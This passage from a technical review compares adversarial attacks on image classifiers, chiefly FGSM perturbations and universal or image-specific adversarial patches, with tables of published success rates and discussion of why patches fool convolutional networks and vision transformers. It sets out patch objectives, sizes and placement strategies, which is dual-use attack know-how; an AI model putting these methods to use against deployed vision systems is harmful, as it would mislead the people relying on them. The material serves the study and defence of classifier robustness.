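This has the same form as FGSM's limit, but it applies to the distance from the disguise instead of from the photograph. The aim is for people to mistake the patch for a harmless sticker. In their experiment, Brown and colleagues instead minimised the Euclidean distance to a tie-dye pattern and cut the patch to the shape of a peace sign. The disguise leaves the optimiser less freedom, so a disguised patch has to be larger to work as well as an undisguised one.

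### LaVAN: a patch for one image

Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN* (short for "localized and visible adversarial noise"), were not trying to make a printable sticker. They wanted to find blind spots in classifiers, using patches that covered only about 2% of the image and none of the main object. Their objective is to maximise

M(y_target | x′) − M(y_source | x′)

where M is a label's score before the softmax and y_source is the label of the original photograph. The first term pushes the image towards the target, and the second pushes it away from the current answer. (Their algorithm subtracts the score of the highest-ranked label at each step.) They write that working with raw scores separates the labels from one another and speeds up convergence.

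At the start, this works much like Brown and colleagues' loss. When the classifier is almost certain of the original label, the gradient of the target's log-probability also raises the target's score and lowers the original label's score with nearly equal weights. That gradient fades as the target's probability approaches 1, whereas the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores keeps the same weights throughout.

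Karmon and colleagues made "image-domain" patches, which stay within the valid pixel range, and "network-domain" patches, which can take any value. They compare the network-domain kind to shining a bright flashlight into someone's eye. Ordinary image files can't store values outside the valid range, so results for network-domain patches are more informative about the network than about any practical attack.

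In the basic form of LaVAN, the attacker optimises the patch for one photograph and one position, taking up to 10,000 steps. When Karmon and colleagues moved such a patch by a single pixel, the network returned to the original label with high confidence. The patch also failed on other photographs, unless they copied a border of the original photograph along with it. The patch evidently depended on the pixels around it. Gu and colleagues also found that patches failed when moved. Their patches of 16 by 16 pixels fooled ResNet-50 on 30.6% of images when the patches were in their original position, and on less than 0.1% after a shift of one pixel.

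In a second experiment, Karmon and colleagues solved this problem as Brown and colleagues did, by using a random photograph and a random position at every step. They drew the photographs from a set of 100 and stopped once the patch had succeeded 30 times in a row with at least 90% confidence. These patches worked on new photographs and in most positions. They also looked somewhat like their targets, with recognisable fur, eyes or overall shapes.

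### The dispute over salience

Brown and colleagues suggest that patches work because they are "much more salient" than any real object. Each ImageNet photograph has only one correct label, so a network has to learn to pick out the most salient item. The researchers present this explanation as a belief and did not test it directly. In one of their controls, a photograph of a real toaster pasted in the same way worked far less well, which shows that a patch is at least more than a small picture of its target.

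#### Gradients and heatmaps

Karmon and colleagues tested the explanation that a patch captures the network's attention by repairing patched photographs. They changed the whole image step by step until the network returned to the original label or, in another version, dropped the target label. They then added up the size of the changes at each pixel. If the explanation were right, most of the change should have fallen on the patch, but the window with the most change overlapped the patch in only 0.13% to 5.4% of cases, depending on the kind of patch and the measure. In a photograph of a sports car that the network had labelled "iPod", the changes strengthened the front of the car and barely altered the patch.

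A window placed at random would overlap a patch in the corner about 2.6% of the time. Six of Karmon and colleagues' eight results are well below that figure, and two are about twice that figure. Some of the shortfall may come from the test's design, because they put every patch in the bottom right corner, while the main objects in ImageNet photographs are usually near the centre.

A more basic problem is that the gradient shows where a small change would affect the answer most, which is not necessarily where the answer came from. *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, 2018) argues that the patch must be the cause of the error, because it is the only part of the image that the attacker changed. If a method for explaining the network's answers fails to highlight the patch, it has missed the cause.

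Subramanya and colleagues examined Grad-CAM, a method that produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a label. It weights the activations in a late layer of the network by the gradient of the label's score, adds them up and keeps the positive values. On VGG19, an ordinary patch covering 8.2% of the image received 76% of the heat, which seems to support Brown and colleagues. But when Subramanya and colleagues added a penalty for heat on the patch to the training loss, the patch received only 6.8% of the heat, less than the 8.2% of the image it covered. It still produced the target label on 78% of images, down from nearly 100%.

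Even ordinary patches sometimes failed to show up in heatmaps. On another network, trained to give better heatmaps, Subramanya and colleagues' universal patch for "tv" received 98.2% of the heat, while their universal patch for "bus" received 0.0% but still succeeded on 92.6% of images. A heatmap can therefore be almost blank at the patch even when the patch determines the label, which weakens the inference that Karmon and colleagues drew from their own heatmaps.

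#### Large receptive fields and unlimited votes

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examines the network's internal features instead. ResNet-50 computes a grid of local features, and its final label scores are the average of the scores that each feature would give on its own. Each feature's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, measures 483 by 483 pixels. This is larger than the whole 224-by-224 image, so even a small patch can influence most of the features.

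Xiang and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a patch covering 3% of the image, and the network misclassified 99.9% of them. The patch raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9% to 84.4%. Since most were already wrong before the attack, the number of local predictions for a label seems to matter less than their strength. The patch created extremely high local scores for the wrong label, and averaging does not limit how much one position can contribute. Suppose 40 of 49 positions favour the correct label by 5 points each, while the other nine favour the wrong one by 30 points each. The wrong label wins by 270 points to 200.

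This supports part of Brown and colleagues' account, since the patch contributes far more to the score than its size suggests. It is also compatible with Karmon and colleagues' result, because a region can contribute a great deal to a score even if small changes there make little difference. But Xiang and colleagues explain the patch's effect with only large receptive fields and unlimited averaging, without assuming that training with single labels teaches a network to detect the most salient object.

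Other results suggest that receptive fields matter. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre of an image fooled ResNets more often than patches in the corners, even when the main objects were in the corners. Central pixels probably influence more of the network's units. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) reports that, among models that label every pixel of an image, those with wider receptive fields are more vulnerable to patches, and attributes this mainly to attention.

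#### Attention in vision transformers

Attention is the central operation of vision transformers, a newer type of classifier. A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, often of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token receives information from all the others. The network compares a "query" computed from one token with a "key" computed from each of the others, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' contents. Any tile can therefore influence the tokens of all the other tiles within a single layer.

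Gu and colleagues trained the transformer DeiT-small and a similarly sized ResNet-50 with the same settings, then repeated Karmon and colleagues' gradient measurements. A patch the size of one tile, which covers 0.51% of the image, accounted for 0.42% of the total gradient in ResNet-50 and 1.98% in DeiT-small. The strongest single gradient lay inside the patch in 0.17% of cases for ResNet-50 and 8.3% for DeiT-small. Karmon and colleagues' finding therefore holds for the ResNet. In the transformer, the patch accounts for more of the gradient than its area would predict, although the strongest gradient still lay outside it in more than 90% of cases.

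Gu and colleagues also divided the attention scores by a number greater than 1 before the softmax, so that no single tile could take nearly all the weight. This made the transformer harder to fool, which is better evidence than a heatmap that attention helps patches to succeed. Attention does not simply go to anything unusual. When Gu and colleagues damaged 96 of the 196 tiles with noise, blur and similar corruptions, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%.

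Lovisotto and colleagues explain how a patch can capture attention. In a trained transformer, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys a separate one. If the patch moves its key towards the queries, that key becomes the best match for most of them. An ordinary patch attack makes little use of this because the softmax leaves little gradient on the attention weights, typically about a twentieth of the gradient that flows through the tokens' contents. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a loss that directly rewards a high match between the patch's key and all the queries, measured before the softmax. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also targets attention, but according to Lovisotto and colleagues it optimises the weights after the softmax, where the gradient is weak.

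Lovisotto and colleagues' patches also worked against DETR, a transformer that locates and labels the objects in a scene. The patches stopped DETR from detecting other objects and cut its mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, to below 3%. Brown and colleagues had expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster, with no effect on the rest of the picture. Lovisotto and colleagues optimised their patches to disrupt detection, so the result doesn't show what a toaster patch would do, but it does show that a patch can affect detection well beyond its own area.

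Attention doesn't explain every difference between models. Gu and colleagues found that Swin transformers, which restrict attention to local windows, resist patches as well as convolutional networks do. But *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (Shao, 2023) found a Swin model easier to fool than a standard vision transformer of the same size, at every patch size tested. Shao used larger, universal patches aimed at a chosen label, while Gu and colleagues attacked single tiles of individual images and counted any wrong label as a success. Which architecture is weaker may therefore depend on the kind of patch.

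### Newer ways to make a patch

Most later methods keep the loss for the target label but change other parts of the attack. In Brown and colleagues' method, the attacker fixes the patch's shape in advance. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which targets the image-and-text model CLIP, optimises the mask as well as the pattern, so the patch has no fixed outline. Its objective adds one penalty on the mask's total size and another on abrupt changes in the mask and the pattern, which favours small, smooth patches.

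Shao's method trains a generator instead of optimising the patch's pixels directly. The generator is a small network of five convolutional layers that turns random noise into a patch. The program pastes the patch at a random position and uses the error for the target label to update the generator's weights. Shao describes the structure as similar to a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator and a second network, the discriminator, train against each other. Here, the classifier under attack takes the discriminator's place and doesn't change during training. The attacker still needs the classifier's gradients, so the method is white-box.

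Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, provide another way to keep a patch realistic. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) describes a generator whose first patches had harsh textures that were conspicuous and hard to print. The next version changed the compressed representation inside a pretrained diffusion model, which then decoded the result into a natural-looking picture. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several related attacks, mostly against object detectors. One combines a diffusion model with expectation over transformation to make printable patches.

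Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, combine a generator with a method for choosing the position. The generator starts from an ordinary picture and produces a patch that minimises three losses:

L = −log P(target) + distance from the picture in pixels + distance from the picture in VGG16 features

The last two terms serve the same purpose as Brown and colleagues' tie-dye constraint. The attacker computes a Grad-CAM heatmap on a surrogate, a ResNet-50 that stands in for the model under attack, and places the patch at the hottest point. On one vision transformer, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels fooled the model on 98.4% of images when placed at the hottest point and on 2.7% when placed at random. The attack is therefore less convenient than a universal sticker, because the attacker must have each photograph in advance and compute a gradient for it on the surrogate. Training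 took up to 24 hours on one graphics card.

With the target-label loss alone, the attack by Kazoom and colleagues succeeded on about 74% to 76% of images. Adding both realism terms raised this to between 97.9% and 99.99%, which is surprising because extra constraints usually weaken an attack, as they did for Subramanya and colleagues. Kazoom and colleagues think the added terms stabilise training.

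Kazoom and colleagues call their method a conditional GAN, but their training algorithm contains no discriminator. They also call it black-box, and an attacker can use the surrogate to choose the position without the victim's gradients. However, the first loss term is the victim's own probability for the target label, and the algorithm updates the generator with the gradient of the total loss. That gradient would normally have to pass through the victim model. An attacker who can only see outputs would have to estimate it from many queries. Kazoom and colleagues don't describe such a step, so it is unclear how much access the attack needs.

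## How large must each attack be, and how often does it succeed?

An attacker who can compute a network's gradients can defeat most undefended classifiers, either by changing pixel values slightly across the image or by covering a small part of it. On ImageNet, an iterative gradient-sign attack can make a network misclassify about 99% of images while changing no pixel value by more than 16 grey levels. A universal patch that covers a tenth of the image can produce a chosen label about 90% of the time. FGSM, which takes a single step, is much less effective. The error rate it causes on ImageNet has stayed between about 50% and 70%, and a larger ε barely raises it until the picture becomes unrecognisable.

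### FGSM on digits and small photographs

The first published success rates, from 2014, are now mostly of historical interest because the networks were small and the perturbations large. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with an ε of 64 grey levels. A shallow softmax classifier, which computes little more than one weighted sum of the pixels for each digit, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test set. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%. The maxout network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%, compared with 79.3% for the softmax classifier.

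On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked test images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The attack used an ε of 0.1 on the rescaled images, which moved each value by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

With ten labels, a classifier that guessed at random would be wrong 90% of the time. Under attack, the two maxout networks did about as badly as guessing. The softmax classifier did far worse, because FGSM changes each image in a direction chosen to make the correct label less likely, rather than at random. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so a network with a 65% error rate under attack still does much better than guessing and classifies 35% of images correctly.

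### FGSM on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on Inception v3, one of the best convolutional networks of its time, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The network's error rate was about 22% without an attack and about 63% to 69% under FGSM, for ε from 2 to 32 grey levels. Increasing ε sixteenfold therefore changed the error rate by only about six percentage points. They also tested four networks from the Inception family on 1,000 images each, at an ε of 16, and found error rates between 62% and 70%.

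In many of these errors, the correct label was still among the network's top five predictions. On one of the Inception v3 networks, the top-1 error was 65% and the top-5 error was 46%, so this happened on about a fifth of the images. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives the example of a network that mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. ImageNet has many such closely related labels, and an untargeted attack succeeds even if it only changes the prediction to a similar label.

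Aiming at the label with the lowest probability should produce more serious mistakes, such as an airplane instead of a dog. Kurakin and colleagues ran this attack both in one step and iteratively. They also ran the iterative attack in its plain form, which only pushes away from the correct label. The accuracy that Inception v3 had left, from about 78% without an attack, was as follows:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
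|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely label | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Many steps away from the correct label | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

These figures are the percentage of images that kept their correct label. An accuracy of 0.7% therefore means the attack caused some error on 99.3% of the images, but the wrong label was not necessarily the least likely one.

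### Why a single step stops gaining

A larger ε does not always help the attacker. In the one-step attack on Inception v3, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 29.5% when ε went from 8 to 16. If the loss were linear, doubling ε would double the change in the loss, and accuracy could only fall.

FGSM computes its direction only once, and the gradient's signs are reliable only near the original image. A larger ε moves the image further along the same line, where the best direction for many pixel values is different. Some of these values then move in a direction that helps the network classify the image correctly.

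An iterative attack recomputes the gradient's signs at each step. At an ε of 2, Kurakin and colleagues' schedule allows only two or three steps, and the iterative attack reduced accuracy to 23.3%, slightly lower than the 30.8% from a single step. At an ε of 16, it allows 20 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.7%, compared with 29.5% from a single step. The number of steps increased along with ε, so the table doesn't completely separate their effects, but the one-step row shows that a larger ε alone gains almost nothing.

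In their work on the physical world, Kurakin and colleagues raised ε as high as 128 grey levels. Even at the smallest ε, FGSM cut top-1 accuracy by half. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to an ε of 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. An ε of 128 can turn a mid-grey pixel black or white, and people can no longer recognise the picture either, so the last part of the fall is not evidence of successful adversarial examples. They therefore limited their other experiments to an ε of 16, which they describe as looking like slight noise, if people see it at all.

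The third row of the table is harder to explain. Taking many steps away from the correct label should also drive accuracy close to zero, but the network still classified about a quarter of the images correctly. At an ε of 16, the correct label ranked first on 25.9% of the images and in the top five on only 28.8%, so the attack almost always either left the label in first place or removed it from the top five. Kurakin and colleagues don't explain this floor in accuracy, and it hasn't appeared in more recent experiments. For instance, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' 20-step attack left a CIFAR-10 network with almost no correct answers.

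### FGSM on newer networks and in newer tests

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares one-step and multi-step attacks on a ResNet-50 in the white-box setting, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an ε of 16 grey levels. FGSM, which takes one step, produced a wrong label on 49.2% of the images. Ten steps of 1.6 grey levels each, which add up to the same 16, produced a wrong label on 99.6%. The network, images and ε were the same, so the nine extra gradients account for the whole difference. Adding momentum, which carries part of the previous direction into each new step, raised the rate to 99.9%.

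Part of the gap between the 49.2% and the 65% that Kurakin and colleagues measured at the same ε may come from how the errors were counted. Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of Kurakin's images before the attack. If the model still misclassified those images afterward, FGSM fooled roughly 55% of the images the model had classified correctly. Wang and colleagues define an adversarial attack as one on correctly classified images, and if their test images meet that definition, the two results differ by about six points.

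The effect of FGSM also levels off on a vision transformer as ε grows. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), which compares optimisers and includes FGSM as a baseline, reports that the transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 22.6% at an ε of 8, 16.0% at 16, 13.2% at 32 and 12.7% at 64. The first doubling of ε lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and the last by only 0.6. Accuracy levels off close to the 10% that guessing would give, whereas Inception v3 still classified about a third of ImageNet images correctly. The dataset and the number of labels differ as well as the network, so these figures don't show that transformers are easier to fool.

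### How large a universal patch must be

Brown and colleagues tested their toaster patch at a range of sizes. For each size, they pasted it at random positions into 400 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and counted how often the networks classified the image as a toaster. Their white-box results cover patches trained on one network and a patch trained jointly on five.

According to Karmon and colleagues' summary of the resulting curve, an undisguised patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of cases, and a disguised patch has to cover about 35%. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a square patch would be about 71 pixels wide if undisguised and 133 if disguised. With 400 photographs, sampling error alone makes a 90% success rate uncertain by about three percentage points.

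A patch disguised as tie-dye therefore has to be more than three times as large as an undisguised one to achieve the same result. An attacker who wants people to overlook the patch has to weigh its harmless appearance against its size, since it fills a third of the picture.

#### The real toaster

As a control, Brown and colleagues ran the same test on a picture of a real toaster at the same range of sizes. They describe its performance as relatively poor and the optimised patches as far more effective.

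The comparison is less useful for very large patches, because "toaster" might be a reasonable label for a photograph in which a toaster fills much of the frame.

#### Why so much area?

The patch needs 10% of the image because it has to work on photographs its maker hasn't seen, in any position, and produce one particular label. Brown and colleagues contrast this with an attack by Su and colleagues that changed a single pixel of a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, or 0.1% of its area. The single-pixel attack fooled a network on most images, but the attacker computed the pixel separately for each image and accepted any wrong label. The area a patch needs therefore depends on the task at least as much as on the network.

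### Patches covering two per cent

Karmon and colleagues showed that much smaller patches can be universal too. They attacked Inception v3 with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, which covered about 2% of each 299 by 299 image. They made patches for 14 target labels and tested each on 100 new photographs, always in the bottom right corner.

| Result on new photographs | Valid pixel values only | Unlimited values |
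|---|---|---|
| Target label came first | 74.1% | 89% |
| Target label had at least 90% confidence | 28.3% | 43% |
| Network no longer gave the original label | 78.9% | 100% |

Only the left-hand column is comparable with other patches, because an ordinary image file can't hold the unlimited pixel values. Removing the limit raised the target rate by about 15 percentage points. The choice of threshold made a bigger difference, as the same patch succeeds on 74.1% of images by one definition and 28.3% by a stricter one.

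This test doesn't show that Karmon and colleagues' method needs only a fifth of the area that Brown and colleagues' needs, because Karmon and colleagues' patches stayed in one corner and attacked one network, without rotation or rescaling. For the easier task of attacking one photograph at one position, Karmon and colleagues reported results only for unlimited noise. The target label came first in 91% of about 100 combinations of photograph, target and position near a corner, and its confidence was at least 90% in 79% of them.

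The corner was probably an unfavourable place for the universal patches. When Karmon and colleagues moved the unlimited patches across whole images, the classifier assigned the target label at least 90% confidence at 83% of positions on average, compared with 43% of attempts in the corner test. This agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that patches near the centre fool ResNets more often.

Success also depended on the target label. On photographs of bananas, the valid-pixel patch for "baseball" succeeded 98% of the time and the one for "volcano" 6%. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a network can recognise a baseball from local detail, which fits into a small square, but needs the overall shape to recognise a volcano. They tested too few labels to establish this. Still, the success rate for one target, such as "toaster", may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

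### Ready-made patches on 127 networks

Optimising a new patch for every network takes time, so *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) provides ten finished patches that anyone can paste into test images. Each patch measures 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and has its own target label, such as "banana", "plate" or "electric guitar". Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches jointly on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, using 20 photographs and random shifts and rotations. They then applied each patch to 5,000 validation images and tested 127 networks on the resulting 50,000 images.

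They discuss 15 of the networks in detail. Nine of them show the main pattern:

| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
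| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% |

Only the first three rows are white-box results. Their target rates of 26% to 61% are well below the 90% in Brown and colleagues' curve, but the patches were half as large and had to work on three quite different networks at once.

The table also shows that patches can cause many errors while rarely producing the label the attacker wanted. They raised MobileNet's error rate from 26.3% to 45.9% but produced the target label on only 1.7% of images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, almost eliminated target hits, but the patches still lowered the accuracy of the three networks trained this way by 13 to 16 points. Pintor and colleagues conclude that the patches can disrupt such networks without controlling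 which label they give.

Part of that disruption occurs whatever the pattern, because a patch hides 5% of the picture, sometimes including the part that shows what the object is. Pintor and colleagues also pasted in random patches. Across the 127 networks, accuracy with a random patch closely tracked accuracy without one. The relationship was looser with the optimised patches, so the pattern had effects of its own that varied between networks. The drop in accuracy combines the effects of the pattern and the hidden pixels, while the target rate is much less affected by the hidden pixels.

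### The best position

Pintor and colleagues placed their patches at random, which hides how much the patches' success depends on position. Kimhi, Kimhi and Mendelson (2025) measured this effect in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. They moved the "plate" and "electric guitar" patches from ImageNet-Patch across 2,000 ImageNet images in steps of two pixels, at three sizes. They tested 12,544 positions for each combination of image, patch and size, and published the resulting roughly 150 million ResNet-50 predictions as a dataset called PatchMap.

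The study's preprint describes a sweep of all ten patches over 50,000 images, which would have required about 19 billion predictions. The published comparison of datasets lists only two patches and 2,000 images, and all ten patches appear only in a preliminary test on 50 images.

For each image that the network had classified correctly, Kimhi and colleagues checked whether any position caused a wrong label:

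| Patch | Share of image | "Plate" | "Electric guitar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 by 50 pixels | 5.0% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 by 25 pixels | 1.2% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 by 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

(The study puts the smallest patch at about 2% of the image, but 100 pixels out of 50,176 is 0.2%.)

The same patches succeeded far less often on ResNet-50 when placed at random positions. The largest size caused an error on 39% of images for "plate" and 32% for "electric guitar", and the middle size on 19% for both. Choosing the best position more than doubled the success rate of the large patches and roughly quadrupled that of the medium ones. Reducing the area by a factor of 25 lowered the success rate less than using a random position instead of the best one.

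These conditions favour the attacker. An image counts as fooled if the patch works at any one of 12,544 positions, and an attacker who doesn't know that position in advance would have to try thousands of them on the network. Kimhi and colleagues also don't compare the patches with plain squares of the same size. Some images may lie so close to a boundary between labels that covering the right 100 pixels with anything would change the predicted label. However, ResNet-50 was not among the networks used to make these patches, so patches optimised for it would probably do better.

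The most damaging positions were mostly on the main object, especially on distinctive parts such as a dog's head, though many other positions on the object had little effect. Kimhi and colleagues used this pattern to choose positions without access to the classifier. A separate network marks the pixels that belong to an object, and the attacker places the patch where it covers the most object pixels. On ResNet-50, this raised the success rate of the large "plate" patch from 39% to 46%. Averaged over the networks, the method beat random placement by about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the patch and its size. This is less than the 8 to 13 points reported in the study's summary, and far less than the gain from trying every position.

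### Patches made for individual images and newer networks

If the attacker makes a new patch for each image, the target rate approaches 100%. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested this on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and two sizes of Swin transformer, with "toaster" as the target. They optimised each patch, which measured 84 by 84 pixels (14% of the image), for up to 1,000 steps, and used only images that the network had classified correctly. Brown and colleagues' method succeeded on 97.9% to 100% of images, and Karmon and colleagues' method on 93.6% to 100%.

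Dutta and Zhang also combined the two kinds of limit in an iterative attack that could change only the pixels inside the patch, each by at most 16 grey levels. It still produced "toaster" on 70.5% to 98.8% of images, depending on the network. So a patch of this size doesn't always need unlimited pixel changes to force a particular label.

Dutta and Zhang's method, IAP, is meant to hide the patch without an ε limit. It looks for a region that is important to the network but has enough texture to mask changes, and adjusts the brightness of pixels while keeping their base colour. It succeeded on 99.1% to 99.6% of images. They also showed 28 people with a background in machine learning pairs of original and attacked images. The participants identified the attacked image in 94.5% of cases for the patch limited to 16 grey levels and in 4.2% for IAP.

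People may notice an attack with an ε of 16, at least if it covers only one square and they can compare the image with the original. Yet a patch with no limit on ε can be almost invisible. Both ε and patch size measure what the attacker may change but don't directly measure what people see.

How well a patch works against ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, depends heavily on how the patch is made. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defending transformers, tests patches between 40 and 50 pixels wide, or about 3% to 5% of the image. Its defence raises accuracy on ImageNet under Brown and colleagues' attack by 75.2 points to 78.8%, which implies an accuracy of only 3.6% without the defence. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), the ready-made ImageNet-Patch patches produced their target label on only 0.71% of images when tested on the same type of network, and accuracy stayed above 80%. Adding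 random noise to the images raised the target rate only to between 4.1% and 5.7%.

The patches were of similar size in both cases. The most likely reason for the difference is that the attack in *STRAP-ViT* was optimised for the transformer, while Pintor and colleagues made their patches using three older convolutional networks. A low success rate for ready-made patches is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe from patches in general.

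### Success rates by goal

In the table below, "any wrong label" is the error rate, which in some studies includes images the classifier already got wrong before the attack. "Chosen label" is the target rate.

| What counts as success | Attack and year | Source | Network and images | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | FGSM, 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Shallow softmax, MNIST test set | ε = 64 | 99.9% |
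| Any wrong label | FGSM, 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Maxout, MNIST test set | ε = 64 | 89.4% |
| Any wrong label | FGSM, 2014 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Convolutional maxout, CIFAR-10 test set | ε = 0.1 on rescaled data | 87.15% |
| Any wrong label | FGSM, 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | ε = 2 to 32 | 63–69% |
| Any wrong label | One step towards least likely label, 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3, 50,000 ImageNet images | ε = 2 to 16 | 69–73% |
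| Any wrong label | Many steps towards least likely label, 2016 | Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3, 50,000 ImageNet images | ε = 16 | 99.3% |
| Any wrong label | FGSM, 2026 | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet-style images | ε = 16 | 49.2% |
| Any wrong label | Ten-step iterative attack, 2026 | Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet-style images | ε = 16 | 99.6% |
| Any wrong label | Universal patch with valid pixel values, 2018 | Karmon and colleagues | Inception v3, 100 images for each of 14 targets | 2% of image | 78.9% |
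| Any wrong label | Ready-made patch at random position, 2025 | Kimhi and colleagues | ResNet-50 (not used to make the patch), ImageNet | 5% of image | 32–39% |
| Any wrong label | Ready-made patch at best position, 2025 | Kimhi and colleagues | ResNet-50 (not used to make the patch), 2,000 ImageNet images | 5% of image | 84–94% |
| Chosen label | Universal patch, 2017 | Brown and colleagues | ImageNet networks, 400 images per size | About 10% of image | About 90% |
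| Chosen label | Disguised universal patch, 2017 | Brown and colleagues | ImageNet networks, 400 images per size | About 35% of image | About 90% |
| Chosen label | Universal patch with valid pixel values, 2018 | Karmon and colleagues | Inception v3, 100 images for each of 14 targets | 2% of image | 74.1% |
| Chosen label | Universal patch with unlimited values, 2018 | Karmon and colleagues | Inception v3, 100 images for each of 14 targets | 2% of image | 89% |
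| Chosen label | Ready-made patches, 2022 | Pintor and colleagues | The three networks used to make them, 5,000 images per patch | 5% of image | 26–61% |
| Chosen label | Image-specific patches, 2025 | Dutta and Zhang | Four networks, ImageNet subset | 14% of image | 93.6–100% |
| Chosen label | Image-specific patches with limited pixel change, 2025 | Dutta and Zhang | Four networks, ImageNet subset | 14% of image and ε = 16 | 70.5–98.8% |

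## Which attack does more damage to the same classifier?

Which attack does more damage depends on the network. When the two attacks have budgets of similar strength, changes spread over the whole image do more damage to a convolutional network, while changes confined to one small square can do more damage to a vision transformer. Studies that run both attacks can easily obscure this difference because they tend to count any wrong label as a success for FGSM but only a chosen label as a success for the patch.

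In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, Sen and Dasgupta (2023) ran both attacks on ResNet-34, GoogLeNet and DenseNet-161, three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

### FGSM on three networks

Sen and Dasgupta raised ε from 0.01 to 0.10. They write that an ε of 0.02 changes a pixel value by about 1 out of 255, which is true only if ε applies to normalised inputs. The second column below gives the pixel change for each ε on that assumption, and the other columns give top-1 error.

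| ε as published | Grey levels | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 19.10% | 25.26% | 15.10% |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 83.44% | 82.76% | 79.08% |
| 0.02 | 1.1 | 93.56% | 91.10% | 90.08% |
| 0.04 | 2.3 | 96.24% | 94.66% | 94.04% |
| 0.06 | 3.4 | 97.00% | 95.26% | 94.38% |
| 0.08 | 4.6 | 97.00% | 95.40% | 94.42% |
| 0.10 | 5.7 | 96.92% | 95.40% | 94.10% |

Nearly all the damage comes from the first grey level of change. ResNet-34's error rises by 74 percentage points as ε increases to 0.02, and by only about 3 more after that. An ordinary image file stores only whole grey levels, so the first two attacks, with changes of 0.6 and 1.1, would produce identical files because both changes round to 1.

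These error rates are far higher than the 49% to 69% that Kurakin, Wang and their colleagues measured on Inception v3 and ResNet-50, mostly with a larger ε. The networks, their training and the test images all differ, and no study has isolated the cause of the gap. FGSM therefore has no typical error rate on ImageNet.

Many of the errors are small. At an ε of 0.02, ResNet-34 still had the correct label in its top five for 39% of the images, and DenseNet-161 did for 49%. DenseNet-161 labelled a tiger shark as a great white shark with 90% confidence. GoogLeNet still ranked "goldfish" first for the goldfish, with 5.5% confidence, according to Sen and Dasgupta's table, although they state that none of the networks recognised any of their four example images under attack.

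### Patches on the same networks

For the second attack, Sen and Dasgupta used square patches with five target labels and sides of 32, 48 and 64 pixels, which cover 2.0%, 4.6% and 8.2% of the image. The table gives the target rate for each size, in the same order.

| Target label | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cock | 78.8 / 92.0 / 97.8% | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.9% | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01% |
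| Balloon | 81.2 / 92.4 / 97.4% | 85.1 / 95.7 / 98.8% | 14.7 / 35.4 / 40.3% |
| Computer keyboard | 0.0 / 68.5 / 93.0% | 17.2 / 80.8 / 97.2% | 0.0 / 0.1 / 47.5% |
| Electric guitar | 54.5 / 87.1 / 95.9% | 70.1 / 93.6 / 98.8% | 1.9 / 6.0 / 46.7% |
| Radio | 22.4 / 75.5 / 94.0% | 7.7 / 81.3 / 95.6% | 0.5 / 8.9 / 43.4% |

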